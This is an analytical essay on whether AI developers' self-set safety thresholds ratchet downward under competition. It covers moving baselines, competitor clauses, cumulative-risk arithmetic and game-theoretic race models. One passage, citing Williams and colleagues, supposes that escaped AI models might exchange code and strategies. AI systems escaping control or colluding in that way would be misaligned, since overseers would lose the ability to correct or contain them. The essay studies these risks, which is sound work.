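# How competitors' crossings can ratchet AI safety thresholds downward

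## The ratchet claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI developers set their own safety thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger protections once one of its models has that ability. Companies began to publish such commitments in September 2023, and sixteen of them agreed to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with a published policy, nine of which define thresholds by ability. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a policy and comply with it, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

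Each company's safety threshold binds only that company, but the danger depends on what all of them do. A developer that keeps to its threshold while a rival ignores a similar one may lose customers and, in its own view, prevent very little harm. If it relaxes its threshold for that reason, it may give the next company a reason to do the same, and so on until no threshold binds anyone. The ratchet claim is that AI developers' standards are falling in this way, or will.

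### Thresholds and safeguards

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the model's risk: training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting access, and protecting its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. A *safety framework* is the published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards.

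OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how the parts fit together. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" level when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help counts only if it goes beyond what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not deploy a model at this level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, a model can, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach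 to the most serious risks.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, once the model exists and the money is spent. Setting a limit beforehand reduces that temptation. Their argument is about limits on estimated harm, but it also applies to limits on ability. A ratchet would weaken this safeguard, because a limit that moves whenever a rival crosses it gives little protection against reasoning in hindsight.

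Comparison with rivals can affect two decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes them in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer first decides whether the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer decides whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. A company can be strict on one decision and lenient on the other.

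### Fixed and moving baselines

Developers mostly estimate a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. They seldom try to state its total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which leaves little data for estimating an absolute probability. The policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparison is easier. It was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London.

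Much then depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) draws the distinction that matters most for the ratchet. Its "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. This is a *fixed baseline* because new models don't change it. The "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it is a *moving baseline* that shifts when a more dangerous model appears.

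The same model can pass against a moving baseline and fail against a fixed one. Suppose a model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The added risk is large compared with the tools of 2021 or 2023, but it may be close to nothing against a moving baseline if a rival's model already gives nearly the same help to anyone who asks. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Alaga and Chen warn that under moving baselines every model may look safe as an increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They also reviewed developers' policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied.

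In their definition, the moving baseline follows the *most* risk-enabling models on the market, so a single careless release is enough to shift it. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

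There are still respectable arguments for a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unconnected with AI. These are fair points about competitive disadvantage and realism, but they don't address the worry about accumulation. The Forum raises a possible compromise in which developers commit to standards as stringent as the current level across the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. If "current" means whatever the others are doing at the time, that commitment is itself a moving baseline, and it holds only until one of them lowers its standards.

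In practice a framework can contain both kinds. OpenAI measures a model's biological ability against the tools of 2021, which is a fixed baseline. But its framework also has a *competitor clause*, which lets a developer change its requirements because of what a rival has done. OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards, so they can weaken while the threshold stays the same, and a reader who checks only the threshold will see no change. A fixed baseline keeps the cumulative risk in view but doesn't reduce it, which is why Alaga and Chen ask developers both to name their baseline and to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

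### The ratchet, step by step

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, have frameworks that require the same safeguards for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon: refusals that withstand determined users, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and checks on who may use the model for advanced biology.

A finishes such a model first and releases it with easily bypassed refusals as its only safeguard. B's model, of similar ability, is ready soon afterwards. Measured against the tools of 2021, it is as dangerous as B expected, and B's framework calls for the full set of safeguards. But B decides that releasing it with fewer would make the world only slightly worse, because anyone with bad intentions can already use A's model. B keeps its strong refusals and monitoring but drops the checks on users.

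C had intended to keep its checks, but it now faces a market in which nobody else checks users. Its model is slightly more capable than the other two. C compares itself with B, the more careful of its rivals, concludes that a release without checks would add only its model's slight extra ability, and goes ahead. When A returns with a stronger model, its baseline includes C's release, so A can also call its next step small. Each developer has compared its model only with the latest releases, not with the situation before A's earlier release. Nothing in the process pushes standards back up. B could restore its checks, but by its own reasoning they would now achieve even less than when it dropped them.

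B's conclusion that it adds little risk may also be wrong. Would-be attackers may not know that A's model can help them, and may already be using B's because it is better known. Switching may be awkward, particularly from a company's hosted service to an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download but which needs suitable hardware to run. Two models with different strengths may also help an attacker more than either alone. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about A's model and could easily switch to it, and they think dangerous models are likely to complement each other. The argument that B adds little risk is weaker still for accidents. If a model gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a second careless developer brings in its own users.

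### A sudden drop or a slow accumulation

Standards could fall in two ways. A single defector could set off a rapid drop, as other companies cut their safeguards to stay competitive. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company in effect sets the industry's baseline. Or many developers could each accept a small increase in risk, and the increases could add up without anyone noticing, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic.

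A sudden drop should show up as several companies loosening their rules within a short period, after an event that everyone can name. If the others only want to match the defector, they stop when they reach its level. Slow accumulation has no such stopping point, because each developer adds a little risk to what is already there. It can happen even if no one feels competitive pressure, since a conscientious risk team that uses a moving baseline could calculate correctly and still approve every step. This also makes slow accumulation harder to catch, and Williams and colleagues expect it to provoke a less immediate public reaction.

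Some of those who have raised this worry work for the industry. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that a company that takes into account the models it *expects* from competitors may behave recklessly partly because it expects them to do so. This could happen before any company has crossed a threshold. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum used the term "risk creep" for a slower form, in which several models may together increase risk significantly even though each adds only a small amount that crosses no threshold for "net new" risk. The Forum added that irresponsible actors might release risky models and shift the baseline for everybody. GovAI's October 2025 brief presented both forms and included a survey of the companies whose policies permit comparison with rivals. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argued that when one company adopts trigger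 conditions that are weaker or harder to verify, the others come under pressure to match it.

The developers' own association describes the problem in much the same terms as outside researchers, which gives the concern some support. But these are arguments about what incentives and baselines could produce. Showing that developers have actually behaved this way requires a stricter test than finding that standards have slipped somewhere.

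### Five links

For a particular episode to count as a ratchet, five things have to be true:

1. A rival crosses a capability threshold without comparable safeguards.
2. A second developer lowers its safeguards, raises its threshold or cuts its testing.
3. The rival's act caused that change, and better evidence, cost or politics did not.
4. The lowered standard becomes the reference for a further developer.
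5. Nobody restores the earlier standard.

Links 1 to 3 alone make a *one-step relaxation*, in which one developer lowers its standard because of a rival's act and the process ends there. All five links together make a *ratchet*. A one-step relaxation can do serious harm, but only a ratchet gives much reason to expect standards to fall again.

It is difficult to establish even that a competitor has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant threshold. If a developer cannot be sure about its own model, its judgement of a rival's deserves some scepticism, especially as companies keep some safeguards confidential. Developers also define thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyberattack thresholds of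 OpenAI and Google DeepMind and find that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A developer may therefore respond in good faith to a crossing that never happened, or to one that it merely predicts. The response is real in both cases, but it is weaker evidence for a ratchet because the crossing that supposedly started it is missing.

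A company can lower its standard in the text of its framework or only in its conduct, and either can change without the other. For example, a company may adopt a competitor clause, which permits it to relax its standard, and never use it, or it may leave its framework untouched and quietly give its testers less time. A rival's crossing also does not make relaxation inevitable. Williams and colleagues mention the commercial value of a reputation for safety and the advantage of being ready for future regulation. They also see a legal danger in retreat, because a company that has recognised a risk, adopted safeguards against it and then weakened them will struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

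Most candidate cases will probably fail on causation. Competition puts pressure on safety work whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a company that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A developer that shortens its tests under that general pressure has lowered its standard, but not because a particular rival crossed a threshold. Timing alone cannot establish the cause, since in a fast-moving industry almost any change comes shortly after some rival's release. A public statement that names the rival is better evidence, but a company that wanted to relax its standard anyway has a strong incentive to blame somebody else. The most convincing case would combine a stated reason with internal records from before the decision, or with a comparison to similar developers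 that did not face the same rival.

The fourth link distinguishes a ratchet from several companies responding separately to the same defection. If A defects and B, C and D each respond directly to A, several one-step relaxations happen at once, and thresholds should stop falling near A's level. In a ratchet, C acts partly because of what B did. Evidence for this might be a document in which C cites B's reduced safeguards, or appeals to an "industry standard" that B's move had just lowered. A sudden drop can therefore be a ratchet if each company that relaxes its threshold adds to the pressure on those that haven't, but the speed of the drop doesn't prove it.

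It takes time to establish that a lowered standard has not been restored, because a developer may suspend a safeguard for one release and reinstate it for the next. The evidence of a ratchet is stronger if the developer releases later models under the lower standard after the original reason for it has disappeared, for example because the rival has repaired its own safeguards.

### When a lower standard is a justified revision

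Some thresholds are set in the wrong place, and correcting them is part of what a safety framework is for. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and OpenAI, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, calls its own a "living document" that it expects to change as it learns more. Suppose a developer treats a high score on written biology questions as a sign that its model can help novices make a weapon. Careful laboratory trials then show that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. Raising the required score would loosen the written rule without increasing the danger the developer tolerates. Links 1 and 3 are both missing, because the change did not depend on a rival crossing a threshold and was caused by better evidence. The useful test is whether the developer would have made the same change if its competitors had released nothing, and in this example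 it would have.

It is hardest to tell whether a change is part of a ratchet when the evidence for it comes from a rival's release. An earlier version of Google's framework, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, allowed for weaker security where a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This combines two arguments. The first is that similar models are already out, so another adds little. That argument relies on a moving baseline, so a change based on it can be part of a ratchet. The second is that experience with those models has shown the ability to be less dangerous than people feared, which would be a reason to revise the threshold whoever had released them. The second argument is legitimate, but its strength depends on how much the experience can show. A developer can learn a good deal from a quiet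 year about frequent harms, such as routine fraud, but much less about a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because a year without one would be expected even if the models had made it considerably more likely.

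## When relative standards keep falling and when they stop

A developer can set its safety standards relative to its rivals in several ways, and only some of them produce a ratchet. It might match the least careful rival, allow itself a small addition to the risk that already exists, or try to stay slightly safer than the rival it is watching. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows where each rule leads. The calculations assume that developers follow these rules, whereas equilibrium models of technology races are used to work out whether a developer would gain by following them.

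### Matching the weakest

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures the strength of a developer's safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests they stop. Five developers start at 0.9, so one dangerous request in ten gets through. Then one developer drops to 0.6. If the other four match it, four in ten get through at all five.

Failures have quadrupled, but standards have stopped falling because all five developers are now at the same level. Standards will fall again only if a developer drops below 0.6 for its own reasons, as a new company with no safety team might.

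The same fall can take many steps. Suppose the four developers match the industry average instead, while the defector stays at 0.6. The average is now 0.84, so they move to 0.84. That lowers the average to 0.79, and they move again. After ten rounds they are at about 0.63, and they never go below 0.6. Someone who saw only the first few rounds could easily think the standards would keep falling forever.

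The drop may also outlast its cause. If the original defector goes back to 0.9, the weakest level on the market is still 0.6 because the four others are there. They have no reason to move up, and their lower level gives the original defector a reason to come back down.

### Adding a little to the current total

Now suppose each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current yearly risk of a catastrophe. The risk starts at 1%. Together, developers make 20 releases a year, each release uses its full allowance, and old models stay in use. The total reaches 3% after one year, 5% after two and 11% after five. No developer has to break the rule for this to happen. Each release also looks more modest than the one before, because the first raises the total by a tenth and the fortieth by only about a fiftieth.

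*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. This happens if developers define the increase allowed for each release as a percentage of the current risk. For example, if each release may add a tenth of the current total and there are 20 releases a year, a 1% risk grows to 6.7% after one year and 45% after two. If the allowed increase is a fixed amount, the risk grows only linearly, unless the number of releases per year also rises. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms because percentages hide the size of the harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for instance, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

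Medical researchers know the same problem from "non-inferiority" trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most negligibly worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, proposes restoring a fixed baseline by basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo.

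A cap on total risk would stop the rise altogether. If developers together may not take the yearly risk above 3%, they reach the cap in the first year. After that, a developer that wants to release a riskier model must first lower the risk elsewhere, by strengthening safeguards or withdrawing an older model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines "risk tolerance" as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and holds that regulators should in principle set that level through democratic processes.

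Limiting how much risk each model adds to a fixed baseline caps the total risk only in some cases. Suppose the baseline is the 1% risk in a world without modern AI, and no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points on its own. If the models are perfect substitutes, an attacker who has one gains nothing from a second, so the total stays at most 1.1% however many models developers release. But if each model adds a separate harm, 40 models can add 4 points and bring the total to 5%, the same as under the moving baseline.

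| Limit on releases | Yearly risk after 20 releases | After 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points above the current total | 3% | 5% |
| A tenth of the current total | 6.7% | 45% |
| 0.1 points per model above the fixed baseline, models are substitutes | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 points per model above the fixed baseline, harms add up | 3% | 5% |
| Cap of 3% on the total | 3% | 3% |

Whether models are substitutes depends on the kind of harm. To estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. A second model that is a pure substitute changes none of these, but one that reaches new attackers raises the number of attempts, and one that supplies a missing skill raises the chance of success. Substitution hardly makes sense for loss of control over an AI system. Williams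 and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of losing control, a second could double it, and escaped models might even exchange code and strategies. Limits on individual models therefore help most against attackers who can easily switch between them, and least against accidents and loss of control.

The US rocket industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). According to Koessler and colleagues, it later switched to one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. The separate limits had capped the total risk because there were only three hazards. A limit on each AI model would not cap the total in the same way, because the number of models isn't fixed.

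*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the argument from substitutes to open-weight models that merely replicate what is already cheap and accessible, and reserves the most intensive testing for those that exceed the best closed models. But it concedes that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, since users can fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. If closed developers also count open-weight models in their baseline, each group can use the other's last release to justify its next one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects the narrower practice of judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, and calls it "a slippery slope".

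### Many developers, small steps

Some critics want to abandon marginal risk as a test. They argue that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by releasing more often. If each release may add at most 0.1 points of risk, a model that adds 0.3 would fail, but three intermediate releases that add 0.1 each would pass and add the same total. Limiting how much risk a developer may add per month would close this loophole, but it would not account for the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

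The same critics also doubt that one developer's share of the risk is small. Perhaps three to ten developers are at the frontier, so dividing the total risk equally gives each between a tenth and a third. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

This division fails when the risk is very large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The probability of catastrophe is then 89.3%. It would be 72% with one developer and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 points, far less than a third of the total.

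The objection is correct, but marginal risk still fails as a test of safety. When the individual risks are small, dividing the total equally among developers works well. If three developers each carry an independent 1% risk, the third adds almost exactly a third of the total. When the risks are large, a developer's marginal risk is small because the total is already high. Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would still hold all of them liable. The worker would have been protected only if several owners had taken precautions together, and considering one owner at a time leaves out that possibility.

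The independence assumption is also somewhat doubtful. Developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably are too, and an extra developer adds less risk than the simple sum suggests. But an extra developer also intensifies competition and makes it harder to agree on restraint. The calculation leaves out both effects.

Relative standards also face a moral objection. If a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding an equally careless laboratory elsewhere does not make its conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues note that people occasionally do apply marginal reasoning to laboratories, regarding the added risk of one more as fairly low when several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, unlike AI developers.

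Defenders of the AI companies reply that hardly anyone justifies building advanced AI on the grounds that its marginal risk is low. They say people build it because they think their participation improves the odds of a good outcome. That may be true of their motives, but the critics object to a test written into company policy. Even if a developer's participation helps, it could still be wrong to weaken a safeguard because a rival lacks it.

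### Staying slightly safer than a rival

In its competitor clause, OpenAI promises to stay safer than its rival, though it doesn't say how much safer. Such a promise would prevent a race to the bottom if developers could see each other's safeguards clearly, because no developer can lower its safeguards to a rival's level while staying safer than that rival. But in practice, each developer has to estimate how strong its rivals' safeguards are.

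Suppose two developers' safeguards both start at 0.90. Each developer aims to stay above the other by a margin *m* of 0.03, but underestimates the other's safeguards by an error *e* of 0.08. The first to adjust sees its rival at 0.82 and lowers its own safeguards to 0.85. The rival then sees 0.77 and lowers its own to 0.80. Each move lowers the standard by *e* − *m*, or 0.05, so after ten moves it has fallen from 0.90 to 0.40. Each time, the developer that just moved believes it is 0.03 safer than its rival but is actually 0.05 less safe. The decline can start without either developer defecting, because the first to adjust mistakenly believes its rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.

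If the error is smaller than the margin, standards don't fall. With *e* at 0.02, a developer sees its rival at 0.88. Staying 0.03 above that would require 0.91, which is higher than its current standard, so it has no grounds to relax. Plain matching is the same rule with a margin of zero, so standards stop falling after one drop only if developers read each other correctly.

The standard can fall even when developers err in both directions. Suppose each developer is equally likely to underestimate or overestimate its rival's safeguards by 0.08. If developers respond only by lowering their own safeguards, the overestimates have no effect and the underestimates still push the standard down. The fall to 0.40 then takes about thirty turns on average instead of ten. More rivals make this worse. If a developer compares itself with whichever of four equally safe rivals looks weakest, and its errors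 are independent, it will underestimate at least one of them about 94% of the time.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect companies to underestimate rivals' safeguards. A rival's observable behaviour may not reveal measures it took before deployment, and different techniques can achieve equivalent protection. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. They may also be biased towards overrating their own measures and underrating those of others, especially under competitive pressure. These reasons don't establish how large the error is, but they make a small margin look unsafe.

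Drug trials again offer a parallel. When some patients in a trial take the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike, and an inferior drug passes more easily. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch treatments, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. That drug can then become the comparator for the next trial, which lowers the standard the next drug has to meet.

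### What stops the fall

If developers only match a competitor's lower standard, standards drop once. They keep falling only if developers keep going a little lower than their competitors, keep misjudging one another, or keep meeting new defectors. Different provisions deal with each of these causes.

Only a cap on total risk fully addresses repeated increments, but it is also the hardest standard to apply. Someone has to estimate the total, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a hard limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack without judging the whole. Someone also has to divide the allowed risk among developers, because five developers who each treat a 3% limit as their own can together add 15 percentage points. Companies are starting from a poor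 position, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

A common minimum for safeguards would be easier to check than a cap, and it would limit how far standards could fall under any of the three rules. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar minimum for the thresholds themselves, with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still be stricter. They acknowledge that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number, and that no oversight body yet exists to enforce the result. A minimum also would not address the increasing number of models above it.

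Because developers can misjudge their rivals, they need a margin larger than the likely error. They can widen the margin or reduce the error, for instance by testing each other's models, as some companies have done. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and less reversible. A wide margin will not prevent the first drop after a real defection. If a rival falls to 0.6, a developer with a margin of 0.10 and an error of 0.08 can still drop to 0.62, but no further unless another developer defects.

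An expiry date returns a lowered standard to its old level unless the developer justifies the lower one again. In the example of the two developers who misjudge each other, resetting both to 0.90 after every fourth move would keep the standard from falling below 0.70. Expiry works less well when developers lower their standards to match their rivals'. If B's exemption lapses in March and C's in June, B can renew by citing C, and C can then renew by citing B, long after the developer that first lowered its standard has restored it. To prevent this, a developer should not be able to cite a rival that is relying on an exemption.

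Under a duty to restore, a developer must reinstate its safeguards once the rival that prompted the change has repaired its own, rather than on a set date. A stronger version would require developers to raise their standards in response to rivals as readily as they lower them. Random errors would then tend to cancel out, and with a margin of 0.03 the standard would rise by an average of 0.03 per move until it approached its maximum. Neither version helps much if the rival has released an open-weight model. Copies remain in circulation even if the rival regrets the release, so the reason for the lower standard lasts as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

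## Formal models of technology races

A developer has reason to match its weakest rival, or to go slightly lower, only if doing so benefits it more than keeping its own standard. Game theorists have modeled when that is the case. The best-known models date from before September 2023, when companies began to publish safety frameworks, so they contain no capability thresholds. They describe teams or governments that trade safety for speed, but they can still help to settle whether a competitor lowers its precautions *because* a rival did, and how far precautions would fall.

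### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.4.

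The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so the winner in this example causes a disaster with probability 0.5. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first system counts. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between teams. At *E* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *E* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

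Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, which matters to the team only as far as it minds losing. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

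safety = *µ* / (*E* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* and *E* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut their safety most, since a strong team will probably win without taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *E*, which is the highest level at which the second team would still rather lose than take that risk. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.6.

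The following table applies these formulas to teams whose capability can be as high as 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in each of these cases, and more enmity never reduces it. The one exception is that going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, when *µ* is as high as 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

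Risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to gamble. But risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when it knows everyone's. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

### A low level is not a decline

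The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once, at the same time. The model predicts a low level of safety whether or not the teams were ever safer. It therefore can't show a decline, let alone one in which each cut causes the next. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that safety could fall to the equilibrium as each team trims its own slightly in response to the others. They call this a "ratchet effect" but don't model the steps.

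Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, and *µ* and *E* are both 1. Both teams start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level, without thinking further ahead. The first team cuts its safety to 0.82. The second replies with 0.70, and the next replies are 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54. Each cut prompts the next, as in a ratchet, but the cuts shrink and safety never falls below 0.5.

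The same process can also raise safety. If both teams start with no precautions, the first raises its safety to 0.33, the second responds with 0.44, and the first then moves to 0.48. A reckless team is more likely to win, but its system will probably fail, so it gains by being more careful. Safety falls in the first case only because the teams started above the level that competition supports. If a shock pushed them below that level, their responses to each other would bring safety back up.

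When developers move in sequence, safety standards can decline gradually to a low equilibrium, but sequential moves alone don't make the decline endless or irreversible. For standards to keep falling, something else has to keep changing, such as the number of competitors or the enmity between them, or developers have to misjudge each other, as in the earlier example of two developers who each try to stay slightly safer than the other.

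### When a rival's conduct makes a difference

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race over several rounds between two developers, who can respond to what their rival has just done. In each round, a developer is either safe or unsafe. Safety costs money and takes time, so an unsafe developer moves faster, at speed *v* rather than 1. But it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, with a probability that reaches *p* if it is unsafe in every round. Each round brings some revenue, and the first developer to finish takes a large prize. Others may also discover unsafe work in any round, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

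Each developer follows one of three strategies: always acting safely, always acting unsafely, or acting safely at first and then copying the rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else, so the small revenues can be ignored. If the prize is worth 1 for each round of a safe race, two safe developers share it and earn 0.5 each per round. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast and *p* is 0.6, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 1.5 per round but keeps it only 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6. The safe one earns nothing. Two unsafe developers average 0.3 each. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

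Han and colleagues find that safety is better for the two developers together if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, which is 0.33 at this speed. But imitation favours safety only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 0.78. Between these two values, developers end up unsafe although they would all gain from safety. Below 0.33, unsafe development is both favoured by imitation and better for the developers together, but this counts only their own average gain and leaves out harm to the public. With more than two developers, the middle range widens because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

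The payoffs also imply a third boundary, at 1 − 1/(2*v*) or about 0.67, that matters more for the ratchet. From a *p* of zero up to this boundary, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. It may point to a rival's unsafe release, but it would have cut corners anyway. Above the boundary, the better choice depends on what the rival does. At a *p* of 0.7, an unsafe developer earns only 0.45 against a safe rival, less than the 0.5 it would earn by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns about 0.23 by being unsafe and nothing by being safe. A rival's crossing therefore causes the relaxation only in this range, where the developer would have stayed safe if its rival had.

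Copying a rival's last move has little effect in a short race, because a developer that waits to see an unsafe move before responding is already behind and loses the prize anyway. In a long race, where revenue earned before the finish matters more, both copying and unconditional safety can beat unsafe development. Copying does better than unconditional safety when unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues also argue that the threat of copying deters unsafe behaviour, since the advantage of a first unsafe move soon disappears. By this logic, a competitor clause could help prevent a crossing, provided the rival expects a prompt response that would leave it worse off.

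A developer that copies its rival returns to safety as soon as the rival does. This amounts to relaxing safety by one step with a duty to restore it. Because each developer has only two settings, safe and unsafe, its safety cannot decline gradually. People seem to respond to rivals in roughly this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had.

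### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, adds the option of waiting. In the model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy safely, unless its rival ends the race first. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

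The central result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a close race can make the state that is behind either less careful or more careful. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it uses a risky version only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful when it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader always becomes less safe as its lead shrinks. Whether close competition lowers standards therefore depends on what a laggard could achieve by cutting corners.

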